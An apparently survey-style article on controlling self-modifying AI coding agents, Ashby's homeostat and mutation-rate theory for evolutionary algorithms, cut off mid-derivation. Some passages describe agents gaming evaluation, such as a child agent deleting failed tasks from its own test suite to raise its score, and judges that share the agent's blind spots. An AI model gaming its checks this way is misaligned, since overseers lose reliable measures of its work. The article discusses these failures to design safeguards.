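# Controlling self-modification in evolving AI agents: mutation rates, targets and halting rules

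## What there is to control when an agent changes itself

A self-modifying AI agent is a computer program that makes lasting changes to its own code, instructions, parameters or learning procedure. Most current examples are coding agents, which write and repair software using a large language model and, being software themselves, can work on copies of themselves. The usual method is evolutionary. The system produces altered copies, runs them on a set of programming tasks and builds further copies from those that do well. An earlier design, the Gödel machine proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the rewrite worthwhile. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaced the proof with tests.

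*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a self-modifying agent into a foundation model and a scaffold. The foundation model is the large pretrained model that the agent calls whenever it needs text or code. The scaffold, which many papers call the "harness", is everything around that model: prompts, memory, tools and the control logic that decides what happens next. Usually the foundation model stays frozen and only the scaffold changes, but *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that reasons out edits to its own parameters and applies them in code. Ren and colleagues count a change as self-modification only if it outlasts the task, which excludes notes that an agent keeps during one task and then discards.

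### One turn of the loop

An example of one turn of self-modification starts with a small coding agent. Its scaffold consists of a twenty-line prompt, a tool that runs shell commands and a tool that overwrites a file. It comes with 50 repair tasks, each consisting of a broken program and the checks that a correct repair must pass. The agent solves 20 of them.

1. Choose a parent. At the start there is only one agent to choose. Later the system draws parents from an archive, the stored collection of earlier agents.
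2. Propose a change. The foundation model receives the parent's code and the log of one failed task. According to the log, the agent rewrote a 900-line file in order to alter a single line, and lost a function on the way. The model proposes a third tool, which replaces a given range of lines.
3. Build the child. The agent edits a copy of its own code. The copy is the child, and whatever turns the parent into the child is the mutation.
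4. Test the child. Before any score comes viability: does the child still run, and can it still edit code? If so, the evaluator (the tests and the code that scores them) gives it a mark. This child solves 23 tasks. It repairs seven of the parent's failures and breaks four things the parent got right.
5. Keep it or discard it. An acceptance rule decides. "Keep any child that beats its parent" lets this one into the archive.
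6. Repeat or stop. A halting rule ends the process, for instance after 80 turns or when the money runs out.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write the middle of this loop as three functions. $P$ generates a candidate from the current system $A_t$, $F$ collects feedback on the candidate, and $R$ decides what to retain:

$$A_{t+1} = R(A_t, F(P(A_t))).$$

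$A_{t+1}$ goes back into the right-hand side of the formula. The child in the example now has a better tool for editing files. Its own code is a set of files, so it can use the tool on itself in the next turn.

### Four things to settle

Whoever runs a loop in which an agent modifies itself has to decide how much a child may differ from its parent, which parts may change, which agent becomes the next parent, and when to stop.

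Mutation size is how much a changed agent differs from the version before it. Adding a tool might take thirty lines, while rewriting the prompt from scratch replaces a large part of what steers the agent. Edit scope is the set of parts that are open to change. An owner could open only the prompt, the prompt and the tools, or also the code that picks parents or even the test suite. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Several of the systems in the survey edit part of the improver while the outer search and acceptance rules stay fixed.

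Choosing a parent requires balancing exploration and exploitation. Suppose the archive holds the child that solves 23 tasks and a cousin that solves only 18 but has an unusual way of searching through code, which no descendant has yet built on. Exploitation means building on the child, while exploration means spending some turns on the cousin to find out where it leads, though most of those turns will yield nothing useful. A loop that only exploits can get stuck on a design that no small change improves, and one that only explores never makes use of what it has found.

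It is hard to decide when to stop because the gains seldom end at a clear point. *SkillRevise* (2026), a method that revises written instructions for an agent, stops on success or after a fixed number of revisions. On a benchmark of 86 tasks, it solved 47 with a limit of one revision, and 51, 53, 55 and 56 with limits of two, three, four and five. Whether the one task gained by allowing a fifth revision is worthwhile depends on the resources a revision uses.

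### How the answers depend on each other

Larger edits need more testing. The child above gained three tasks net by repairing seven and breaking four. If the mutation had no real effect and each of those eleven changes was a coin toss, seven or more repairs would occur 27% of the time. A small edit that repaired three tasks and broke none has the same net gain, but that result would occur by chance only 12.5% of the time. For a large rewrite that repaired fifteen and broke twelve, the figure is 35%.

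More generally, suppose an edit flips a share $f$ of all task results and produces a true net gain of $g$. Over $n$ independent tasks, the measured gain has a standard error of about $\sqrt{f/n}$, so it takes roughly $4f/g^2$ tasks for the gain to be two standard errors above zero. For a gain of 6 percentage points, that is about 67 tasks for the timid edit, 244 for the new tool and 600 for the rewrite, all more than the 50 tasks in the suite.

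*SkillAdam* (2026), another method for revising an agent's written skills, ties edit size to this kind of evidence. After each revision it computes the variance of the changes in score across individual cases, averages that with earlier values to get $V$, and sets the budget for the next edit at

$$\max\left(b_{\min}, \left\lfloor b_{\text{base}}\,(1 - V/V_{\max}) \right\rfloor\right),$$

with $V/V_{\max}$ capped at 1. For the child with seven repairs and four breakages the variance is 0.22; for the timid edit it is 0.06. So a revision that helps some cases and hurts others makes the next revision smaller. The rule does nothing to firm up the verdict on the revision just made, which would take more tests.

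Edit scope affects what a score means even more. Suppose the invented agent can edit its own test suite, and a child deletes ten tasks that the parent always failed. The child now passes 20 of 40 tasks instead of 20 of 50, so its score rises from 40% to 50% even though it has repaired nothing. An acceptance rule based only on the percentage would keep it. The child's score also can't be compared with those of older agents in the archive, since they took a different test. The system in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), where evaluators evolve alongside the agents, therefore discards an evaluator's records when it replaces that evaluator. Measured performance drops at each replacement before climbing again.

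Preventing the agent from changing its evaluator does not fully solve the problem if the evaluator shares the agent's blind spots. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy against hidden reference answers stayed the same. They also cite a robotics study in which skill changes kept passing their tests but the robot never completed the target task. The standard precaution is a set of held-out tests, which the system does not use to guide changes or choose among them. Chen and colleagues add that the grader must not share the systematic errors of the judge inside the loop.

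A strict acceptance rule can reject edits that make later improvements possible. Zhou, Yu and colleagues imagine an agent whose web searches keep failing for reasons its logs do not record. The agent edits its logging code. The searches still fail, but the new log shows a date format that the search tool rejects, and the agent fixes it in the next round. A rule that requires a higher score would discard the logging edit, so the agent would never make the repair. Keeping children that score the same as their parents would preserve the edit, but it would also fill the archive with edits that do nothing, and someone or something would still have to pick the next parent from it.

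### When a language model writes the mutation

In traditional evolutionary computing, mutations are random, and the mutation rate is the probability that any one element of the parent changes. At a rate of 1/100, a string of 100 bits changes by one bit per copy on average. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) proposed using a language model trained on human programmers' code changes to make the mutations, so that mutation would be "more like a human than a stochastic event". This would help the invented agent, because random changes to its code would nearly always break it and practically never produce a working line-editing tool.

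Control over the mutation rate is lost, though one can ask a model for a specific rate, with mixed results. *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models* (Yin, Kononova and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts that told two models to change exactly x% of a program, with x between 2 and 40. GPT-3.5-turbo made large changes whatever the number. GPT-4o came much closer, especially at the small settings and with longer instructions. Both models are old, and current ones may well hit the target. But the target is a share of the text, and the amount of text changed is a poor guide to how much the program's behaviour changes.

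In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) evolved small trading programs and measured each change in behaviour by running parent and child on the same market data and counting how often their signals differed. Changing one comparison sign can alter nearly every action, while a long rewrite can alter none. When they only specified low, medium or high strength in the prompt, the correlation between the strength requested and the change in behaviour was 0.018, effectively zero. Training the model on measured changes in behaviour raised the correlation to 0.824. The model had 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better from the prompt alone.

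Model-written mutations also supply variety less dependably than random ones. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, ran mutation with no selection in a toy language for steering an agent around a grid. Each valid child became the next parent, for 300 steps. With a conventional random operator, a chain passed through about 143 different program structures. With a small Gemini model, the median chain passed through about 10 and kept returning to earlier ones. Asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 140 structures on average, while asking for "a small mutation" produced 1.7. The choice of model mattered as well: GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 225 in one chain, and Claude Sonnet 4 in one case never left the structure it started from. I would not carry these numbers over to agents written in Python. Such a loop is awkward to control because the effective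 setting was the wording of the prompt, and Gurkan and colleagues found its effect hard to predict.

So a model-written mutation needs a fuller description than a rate. The description should include the mutation's size and its scope, and scope is often more informative. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that a small edit to the rules governing an agent's control flow can affect many later decisions. For example, changing one line that tells the invented agent when to run its checks affects every task it attempts afterwards.

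Another thing to control is aim, which random mutation lacks. The model writes a change in response to a particular failure, and the change may or may not repair that failure more than others. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) calls this directedness. For a single edit, it is the result on the failure shown (1 if repaired, 0 if not) minus the average result on the parent's other failures. Suppose the invented child did repair the task in the log. It also repaired six of the other 29 failures, so its directedness is 1 − 6/29, or about 0.79. A single edit is weak evidence, so the measure is averaged over many. For blind mutation, with the target failure drawn at random, that average is zero. Directedness is also zero for an edit that removes a cause common to all the failures. Such an edit may be the best one, so low directedness does not make an edit useless.

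### Where ordinary program search ends

Much of this loop also occurs in systems that do not modify themselves. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for better rules about which stored data a language model should drop from its working memory. The system samples a parent from an archive, has a language model write a change, tests the result and stores it if it does well. After a thousand rounds the eviction rule may be far better, but the program that writes the changes is still the same. Zhou, Hu and colleagues also class AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for finding algorithms, as a system that does not modify itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes self-modification as a process that retains a modified agent, which then takes part in the next cycle of improvement.

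Surveys disagree about which agents count as self-evolving. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) excludes cases where a separate, fixed model edits the one that acts. The invented agent would therefore stop counting as self-evolving if an outside model wrote its line-editing tool, even if the resulting child were identical. For control, a more useful distinction is how much damage a mistake can do. A bad eviction rule wastes one evaluation, or a few more if the search builds on it, while a bad agent that enters the archive can write the next edits.

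### How far such systems have come

Research on self-evolving coding agents has grown quickly. Zhou, Hu and colleagues count 108 methods, two from 2023 and 75 from the first three quarters of 2026. There is now little doubt that agents can end up with better scaffolds than they began with. It is harder to tell whether they get better at improving, and Liu and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found two direct comparisons. In MetaRSI-v1, a revised improver added 7.2 points in its second term, while the unrevised one added 4.9 from the same start and with the same budget. Over five terms the totals were 26.2 and 20.7, with gains shrinking in both cases. Revising the improver took resources beyond that budget. The other comparison, in AIDE², showed no measurable difference between the original improver and a research agent that the system had discovered. After three runs each, one finished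 at about 0.782 and the other at about 0.780.

Few other studies have checked this properly. Chen and colleagues found that only four of 26 studies claiming a better improvement procedure compare the earlier and later procedures from identical starting points on equal budgets. Of the 90 studies in their sample that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, only 22% audited two or more reruns of the full loop, so for most of these systems nobody has reported whether a second run would end up near the first.

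## Ashby's homeostat: changing only when something vital is out of bounds

Unlike coding agents, which modify themselves to score higher, the homeostat changed itself only when something had gone wrong, and stopped once the problem was gone. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, finished building it in March 1948 at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) used the machine to support the theory that a purely mechanical brain can learn to behave in ways that suit its surroundings through aimless change, as long as some process discards the changes that fail.

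### Four magnets and a stepping switch

The homeostat has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each unit puts out a current proportional to how far its magnet has swung from the centre. This current runs through coils in the other three units and pushes their magnets. The direction and strength of these connections determine whether the magnets settle. With good settings, a displaced magnet returns to the centre, but with bad ones the units amplify the displacement and the magnets swing away faster and faster.

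Each unit has a stepping switch with 25 positions, and each position gives the unit's incoming connections a different set of values. Four switches provide 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers, so the machine runs through a fixed list, but the list has no pattern and the effect is much the same as drawing new numbers at each step. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back. At smaller angles the switch stays where it is.

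Ashby recorded how two connected units responded to a disturbance. Unit 1 acted on unit 2 through a connection that the operator controlled by hand, and unit 2 acted on unit 1 through unit 1's stepping switch. At first the pair was stable. The operator then reversed the hand-controlled connection, so that the pair amplified deviations it had previously corrected. The magnets ran past their limits and unit 1's switch stepped once. The new position happened to reverse the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, which cancelled the operator's reversal. The magnets returned to the centre and the switch stopped. When the operator reversed the connection a second time, the switch stepped three times before reaching a setting that made the pair stable again.

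The machine also regained stability after a change that Ashby had not thought of when building it. The operator joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre so they could only move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches stepped until it was stable again. When the operator removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new settings depended on it.

### One rule to start and stop

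Ashby's essential variables are the quantities an organism must keep within limits to survive, such as its supply of food and water. In the homeostat, the positions of the magnets represent these variables. A system is ultrastable if it changes its settings whenever they drive its essential variables to their limits, and keeps the first settings that do not.

An ordinary automatic pilot is stable without being ultrastable. If the plane rolls to the right, the pilot moves the ailerons to roll it left. If the ailerons were connected the wrong way round, it would keep rolling the plane further over until it crashed. A homeostat in its place would make the same mistake at first. Once the roll passed the limit, its switches would step through new settings until the ailerons countered the roll, provided the plane had enough height.

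Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, stated the rule in general form. Random variation enters the system through a gate that is open while a chosen condition fails and shut while it holds, so the same condition serves as both the trigger for change and the halting rule. Ashby proved that if such a system comes to rest, the condition holds, because otherwise the next step would change the settings again. The proof does not show that the system will come to rest. The second edition of *Design for a Brain* went further, claiming that all isolated systems of this kind go towards equilibrium. The notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, updated in 2025, calls that an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander indefinitely.

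The halt is temporary, because the system starts changing again the next time a vital variable goes out of bounds. Suppose the owner of the example coding agent, which solves 20 of its 50 tasks, sets a floor of 15. The agent is above the floor, so it doesn't modify itself. If an update to some outside software brings it down to 12, the self-modification loop runs until a version solves at least 15.

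The homeostat's other controls on self-modification are crude. Each step of a switch replaces all the values on it, so there are no small mutations. The machine can change only the values on the switches, while the relay, the 45-degree limit and the timing stay fixed. It has no archive, so it can't choose a parent. If it adapts to one environment, then to another, and then returns to the first, it has to start over.

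The limit must trigger a change before damage becomes fatal, and the damage must affect the quantity being monitored. Ashby cites the case of a girl who could not feel pain, whose mother several times found her leaning against a hot stove. A coding agent with no test for lost data could likewise delete its users' files without triggering any change. The rule also does not help against sudden disasters, because a system that goes from normal to destroyed in one step cannot try another setting. The switch must also wait long enough between changes for a good setting to take effect, but not so long that a bad one can do serious harm.

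### Requisite variety

A regulator also needs enough different responses. Ashby's textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), treats this as the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinguishable states. Let $V_D$ be the number of possible disturbances, $V_R$ the number of responses open to the regulator, and $V_O$ the number of different outcomes. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, then

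$$V_O \ge \frac{V_D}{V_R}.$$

Even a perfect regulator with three responses to twelve disturbances cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. If only one of those outcomes is acceptable, the regulator will sometimes fail.

In self-modification, the formula's condition does not apply to rejecting an edit, because rejection keeps the old agent whatever was wrong with the edit. A reviewer therefore does not need a separate remedy for every possible fault, but still has to tell faulty edits from sound ones and can take in only so much information. A person who can properly check ten edits a day can't regulate a loop that produces a thousand, even if the work is reorganised within that capacity.

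*An Introduction to Cybernetics* attributes the difficulty of regulation to the variety of the disturbances, not the size of the system. A huge agent allowed to edit only one prompt could therefore be easier to regulate than a small one allowed to rewrite anything. The book's simplest remedies are to accept lower standards or give the regulator more capacity. Narrowing what an agent may edit instead reduces the variety the regulator has to handle.

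### Changing the parts separately

Four magnets can wait for a lucky combination, but a large system cannot. Ashby imagined 1,000 parts, each with an even chance of coming right in any one-second trial. If all of them must come right in the same trial, the chance of success is $(1/2)^{1000}$, and the average wait is the reciprocal of that:

$$2^{1000} \approx 10^{301} \text{ trials}.$$

That is about $3 \times 10^{291}$ centuries. Now suppose that each part stays put once it is right. Working through the parts in order takes two trials each on average, so

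$$1000 \times 2 = 2000 \text{ trials},$$

or 33 minutes. (The book prints eight minutes, but its own formula gives 33.) Faster hardware is no substitute for keeping the parts that are right. At a trillion trials a second, the all-at-once search would still take about $10^{289}$ seconds.

The saving requires the parts to be nearly independent. It must be possible to tell that one part is right while the others are still wrong, and changing a later part must not spoil an earlier one. If the parts instead fall into groups of $k$, and all the parts in a group have to come right together, the average number of trials is $(1000/k) \times 2^k$.

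| Parts per group | Average number of trials | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 33 minutes |
| 10 | 102,400 | 28 hours |
| 20 | 52 million | 1.7 years |
| 50 | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | about 700 million years |

A system can still adapt when its parts are moderately connected, but finding a setting that works soon becomes too difficult as the connections increase. Ashby showed the problem on a small scale by letting unit 1 of the homeostat interact with unit 2 and unit 3 at different times. The first new setting made unit 1 stable with unit 2 but not with unit 3. The next made it stable with unit 3 but not with unit 2. Only the fourth setting worked with both.

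Ashby found that an old adaptation can survive a new one only if a "wall" of constant variables separates the parts the old one is using from the settings the new one changes. The wall can be temporary. Ashby therefore proposed that larger brains consist of loosely connected ultrastable subsystems, many of them inactive at any given moment. Such a system tends to adapt piece by piece because that is the quickest way for it to adapt.

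Coding agents often fail both requirements. An evaluator that returns one total score does not show which parts of the scaffold are right, and the parts affect each other. The invented agent's new editing tool fixed seven tasks and broke four. Testing components separately would help show which ones are right, and making them less dependent on each other would help limit what a change to one does to the rest.

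### Bacteria under stress

Some bacteria also change more when they are under stress. DNA damage sets off the SOS response. *Exploring the links between SOS response, mutagenesis, and resistance* describes the first step, in which a protein called RecA gathers on exposed single strands of DNA. The response switches on repair genes, including genes for enzymes that can copy damaged DNA but make more mistakes than the usual enzymes. This raises the mutation rate, which, unlike the homeostat's rate of change, is above zero even without stress.

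According to *The σE stress response is required for stress-induced mutation and amplification*, more than 80% of natural isolates of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* mutate more under stress. In the laboratory process that the paper examines, changes to single DNA letters require at least three active stress responses, including the SOS response. *Mutability and Importance of a Hypermutable Cell Subpopulation that Produces Stress-Induced Mutants* adds that the extra mutations can be confined to certain regions of the genome and, in two known cases, to a small part of the population.

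Biologists disagree about whether the stress response evolved to produce extra mutations. Rosenberg, Shee and colleagues (2012), in *Stress-induced mutation via DNA breaks in Escherichia coli*, argue that the mutations may speed up evolution just when cells are poorly adapted to their environment. *Stress-induced mutagenesis* explains that natural selection could favour this because a cell that mutates more only under stress gains useful mutations without the harm that a permanently high rate does to a well-adapted population. Others think the enzymes exist to keep damaged cells alive and the errors are a side effect. *What is mutation?*, which itself favours regulated mutation, reports the argument that accurate repair of such damage may be hard to evolve.

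*The SOS response increases bacterial fitness, but not evolvability* tested the two benefits separately. It found that the response helped bacteria cope with a sublethal dose of antibiotic but did not make them better at evolving. It also cites evidence that bacteria survive DNA damage less well without the genes involved. These findings favour the by-product view for that kind of stress, but they don't settle the question for starvation, the source of much of the evidence for regulated mutation. The 80% figure doesn't settle it either, since natural selection would preserve a repair system whether or not its errors were useful. Bacteria are therefore an example of stress triggering change, but only weak evidence that the change itself is beneficial. Theorists of evolutionary algorithms have studied mathematically when a poor performer should mutate more.

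### Slow search and the first acceptable answer

Blindly re-drawing settings is slow when one setting has to suit many environments, even if the system has few parts. Ashby worked out a case in which each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and finding a setting for one environment takes a second on average. Finding one that suits three environments takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries.

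Ashby's main reply was to change the parts separately. Another is to search in a model that runs faster than the real thing. Leverrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months by calculation, where a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Testing copies of an agent on short benchmark tasks before using one for real work follows the same idea. A third reply is to use what is already known. In a small example of Ashby's, a searcher looks for black squares on a grid. Finding one takes about 3.6 trials if they are scattered at random, but about 2.4 if the searcher knows that they lie only in certain quarters of the grid. A language model that reads the log of a failed task has far more knowledge to use than that, so we can infer little from the homeostat's slowness about agents whose edits a model writes. The slowness is still a reason for caution about edits that are right only in combination.

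The other objection is that a system can become stable without improving. A homeostat stops at the first setting that keeps it within limits, even if the next would be much better. It does not record degrees of success. Ashby conceded this, but pointed out that a system made of many separate parts does show progress as more of them reach stable settings. Small random disturbances can also improve an ultrastable system. If a setting lets the variables rest close to a limit, a disturbance will soon push them over it and trigger a new setting, while a setting that keeps them well inside will survive. An owner could get the same effect by varying the conditions under which an agent has to stay within bounds. This favours robust agents, though not necessarily ones that solve harder tasks.

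The limits can also be set to require an improvement. For a society, Ashby suggested fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. The owner of the invented agent could raise the minimum from 15 solved tasks to 25. The loop would then run until some version solved 25, or forever if none could, because Ashby's rule doesn't limit the number of trials. If the owner raised the minimum again after every success, the agent would always be out of bounds and would never stop changing.

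## Evolutionary algorithms: how much to mutate

Unlike the homeostat, which could not make small changes, an evolutionary algorithm can change as much or as little of a parent as its designer chooses. For some simple problems, mathematicians have worked out how much change finds the best solution fastest. In these problems, a candidate solution is a string of $n$ bits, and a formula gives its score.

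The simplest algorithm studied is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, named for its one parent and one child. It starts with a random string, copies it, flips each bit of the copy with probability $p$, and replaces the parent if the child scores at least as well. It has no halting rule. Its running time is the average number of children it tests before it first produces the best possible string.

### Why one change per copy

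For a string of $n$ bits, the usual mutation rate is $1/n$, which flips one bit per copy on average. The chance of flipping none is $(1-1/n)^n$, or about $1/e$, so about 37% of children are exact copies of their parents. Another 37% differ in one bit, 18% in two and 8% in three or more. At a rate of $c/n$, the chance of flipping exactly one bit is about $ce^{-c}$, which is highest at the usual rate, $c = 1$.

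That is what a problem like OneMax needs, where the score is the number of ones in the string. If $s$ zeros remain, the chance that a child corrects one of them and changes nothing else is at least $s/(en)$, so the next improvement takes at most $en/s$ tests on average. Summing these waits from $s = n$ down to 1 gives roughly $en \ln n$. Much of that time is spent near the end of the search, since the last zero alone takes about $en$ tests.

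Witt (2011), in *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA*, proved that $en \ln n$ is right up to a term proportional to $n$, both for OneMax and for every other problem in which each bit adds a fixed weight to the score. For 1,000 bits the main term is about 18,800 tests. At a rate of $c/n$ the time becomes

$$\frac{e^c}{c}\, n \ln n,$$

which is smallest at $c = 1$. Halving the standard rate costs 21% more tests and doubling it costs 36% more, but quadrupling it makes the search five times as long.

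This optimum depends on the algorithm testing exact copies of the parent. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) analyses a variant that never tests them. The factor $e^c/c$ then falls to $(e^c-1)/c$, which is 1.72 at the standard rate and 1.05 at a tenth of it. For this variant, a lower rate is always better on these problems, and as the rate approaches zero, the algorithm flips exactly one bit every time.

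### Changing the rate during the search

In another test problem, LeadingOnes, the score is the number of ones before the first zero. If the first $k$ bits are ones, a child improves only if it flips bit $k+1$ and leaves the $k$ bits before it alone. The chance of that is $p(1-p)^k$, which is highest at

$$p = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

So the best rate is one half when one bit is right and one tenth when nine are right. The algorithm can flip many bits early on because most of them don't count yet. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (Doerr and Doerr, 2018) compares this changing rate with fixed ones. The last column of the table below applies its formulas to 1,000 bits.

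| How the algorithm mutates | Running time | Tests for 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of $1/n$ | $0.86n^2$ | 860,000 |
| Best fixed rate, $1.59/n$ | $0.77n^2$ | 770,000 |
| Rate of $1/(k+1)$ | $0.68n^2$ | 680,000 |
| Exactly one bit each time | $0.50n^2$ | 500,000 |

Flipping exactly one bit is faster than even a mutation rate that changes during the run, because it never tests unchanged copies. When Doerr and Doerr let the algorithm flip one, two or three bits, whichever was best at each score, the time fell by about another 20%. Flipping more than one bit helped until half the string was correct.

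Deriving the formula $1/(k+1)$ requires knowing exactly how the problem computes its score. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) calls this the main drawback of rates that depend on the score, because a user who understands a problem well enough to write such a formula may not need to search. Other methods set the rate from recent successes and failures, or store it in the string and let it evolve.

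### When a little more mutation ruins the search

In the cases so far, a poor choice of rate has only slowed the search by a constant factor. It can do far more harm on monotone functions, where turning any zero into a one raises the score, whatever the other bits are. These functions look easy, and an algorithm that flips one bit at a time solves all of them in time proportional to $n \log n$. So does the (1+1) algorithm at any rate $c/n$ with $c$ below 1.

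*Optimizing Monotone Functions Can Be Difficult* (2010) showed that some monotone functions take exponential time once the mutation rate exceeds $33/n$, so in practice the algorithm never finishes on a long string. *Drift Analysis and Evolutionary Algorithms Revisited* (2016) lowered that threshold to $2.2/n$, and the current figure is about $2.13/n$. *When Does Hillclimbing Fail on Monotone Functions* (Lengler, Martinsson and Steger, 2018) proved that the algorithm is still fast on every monotone function at rates slightly above $1/n$.

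*A General Dichotomy of Evolutionary Algorithms on Monotone Functions* (Lengler, 2018) explains how a high mutation rate makes the search fail. In the hard cases, a small group of bits affects fitness much more than the rest, and the group keeps changing. When a child corrects a bit in this group, the algorithm accepts the child whatever happens to the other bits. At a high mutation rate, such a child spoils more bits than it corrects. By the time the spoiled bits become important, many need correcting, and correcting them spoils others.

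Lengler ran this on strings of 10,000 bits. At a rate of $0.9/n$, the algorithm had 99.98% of the bits right after 200,000 rounds. At $4/n$, it had 85% right after 100,000 rounds and no more after 500,000. Larger populations did not move the threshold, but crossover, in which a child combines bits from two parents, did help. A coding agent could fail in the same way if its owner kept changing which tasks counted most, because each accepted edit could improve the favoured tasks while damaging the others.

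Lengler warns that mutating more, the obvious remedy for a stalled search, could make this stall worse. Close to the optimum, most children fail even when the search is working properly, so an algorithm that raises its mutation rate after failures could push itself past the threshold.

### Occasional large jumps

Larger mutations do help when no small one can improve the parent. The standard test is the jump function, which is OneMax with a gap. The score rises with the number of ones until $m$ zeros are left, then drops sharply, and only the string of all ones scores higher. A parent at the edge of the gap has to flip exactly the right $m$ bits at once. At rate $p$ that takes an average of

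$$\frac{1}{p^m(1-p)^{n-m}}$$

tests, which is lowest at $p = m/n$. Doerr, Le and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Genetic Algorithms*, point out that nobody facing a real problem knows $m$ in advance, and that even a small error in the rate is costly when the gap is wide. They also found that tying the rate to the score gives no significant improvement here, since nearly all the time goes on a single score.

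One solution is heavy-tailed mutation, which draws a new mutation rate for every child. The algorithm picks a whole number $a$ between 1 and $n/2$ with probability proportional to $a^{-\beta}$, then flips each bit with probability $a/n$. With 100 bits and $\beta = 1.5$, it picks $a = 1$ about 43% of the time, but picks large values often enough that the average number of flips is 5.5. Flipping eight bits at once is uncommon under this scheme, but extremely rare under standard mutation.

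For a string of 100 bits, these are the average numbers of tests needed to cross the gap:

| Mutation rate | Gap of 3 bits | Gap of 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1/100 | 2.7 million | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Best for that gap, $m$/100 | 0.7 million | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| Heavy-tailed, $\beta = 1.5$ | 1.7 million | 9.3 × 10¹² |

At the wider gap, heavy-tailed mutation is about 2,700 times as fast as the standard rate, consistent with the factor of at least 2,000 that Doerr and colleagues report from experiments. It takes about seven times as long as the best rate, but it doesn't require knowing the size of the gap. It still needs nine trillion tests, which is far too many for a system that runs a coding agent through a benchmark each time. At the narrower gap, which such a system could conceivably cross, heavy-tailed mutation is 1.5 times as fast as the standard rate.

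The drawback is slower progress where small steps are enough. In the same example, a child differs from its parent in exactly one bit 22% of the time instead of 37%, so single-bit improvements take about 1.7 times as long. Doerr and colleagues proved that the slowdown is only a constant factor on OneMax, LeadingOnes and several other problems. It is much greater on the hard monotone functions, which Lengler showed that no power law with an exponent between 1 and 2 solves efficiently. That range includes the 1.5 that did best in the jump experiments.

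An alternative is to start with small mutations and enlarge them only after enough failures to suggest that no small one will work. *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) combines this with mutation sizes drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution centred on the current size. The combination outperforms either method alone when several improvements lie at the same distance, because a larger mutation can find one by chance before the algorithm has failed often enough to move on from smaller ones.

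### Should a poor performer mutate more?

Some bacteria mutate more under stress, and the same policy has a mathematical justification when the score shows how far a string is from the best one. Suppose $d$ letters out of $L$ are wrong. The chance of correcting all of them in one copy, without changing any others, is proportional to $u^d(1-u)^{L-d}$, where $u$ is the mutation rate per letter. It is highest at

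$$u = \frac{d}{L},$$

so a string with 30 wrong letters out of 100 should change 30% of them.

*Monotonicity of Fitness Landscapes and Mutation Rate Control* (Belavkin, Channon and colleagues, 2012) shows that the best rule for setting the mutation rate depends on the goal. If the goal is to get as close as possible to the best string of bits after a single copy, the best rule is to flip every bit when more than half are wrong and none otherwise. This rule works poorly in longer searches because every string is at least half right after one copy, and the rule then produces no further mutations. Over many generations, the best rate rises smoothly along an S-shaped curve as the string gets further from the optimum. All the functions derived in the paper rise with distance from the optimum.

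In another experiment, one genetic algorithm evolved mutation-rate functions for a second one. The inner algorithm evolved 100 strings of ten DNA letters for 500 generations, and the outer one favoured functions that left those strings closest to the target. Over 20 runs, the best functions again raised the rate as distance from the target increased. In 115 datasets measuring how strongly DNA sequences bind to certain proteins, the best rate likewise rose as binding became weaker, and it rose faster where the relation between sequence and binding was more irregular.

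A user rarely knows how far an individual is from the best solution. In *Theory and Practice of Optimal Mutation Rate Control in Hamming Spaces*, Belavkin, Channon and colleagues therefore propose setting each individual's mutation rate to the share of observed individuals that score higher. The best individual seen so far does not mutate, and one outscored by 90% of the others changes 90% of its letters.

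Two features of this work limit how far its results apply to other searches. First, the inner algorithm kept every child, good or bad, whereas the (1+1) algorithm discards the bad ones and so can take more risks. Second, the score has to be a reasonable guide to distance from the optimum. On a jump function, a string one bit from the optimum has one of the lowest scores, so a rule that mutates low-scoring strings heavily would send it back across the gap.

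### The error threshold

An algorithm that does not protect its best parent can lose it through mutation alone. The German chemist Manfred Eigen described this effect in a 1971 paper on the origin of life. Suppose a population of molecules, each a string of $L$ letters, copy themselves with an error rate of $u$ per letter. The best type of string makes $s$ copies for every copy any other type makes.

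Only a fraction $(1-u)^L$ of its copies are perfect. Errors in other strings almost never recreate the best one, so its share of the population can hold up only if

$$s(1-u)^L > 1.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\ln s > -L\ln(1-u)$. For small $u$, $-\ln(1-u)$ is almost the same as $u$, so the condition becomes

$$uL < \ln s.$$

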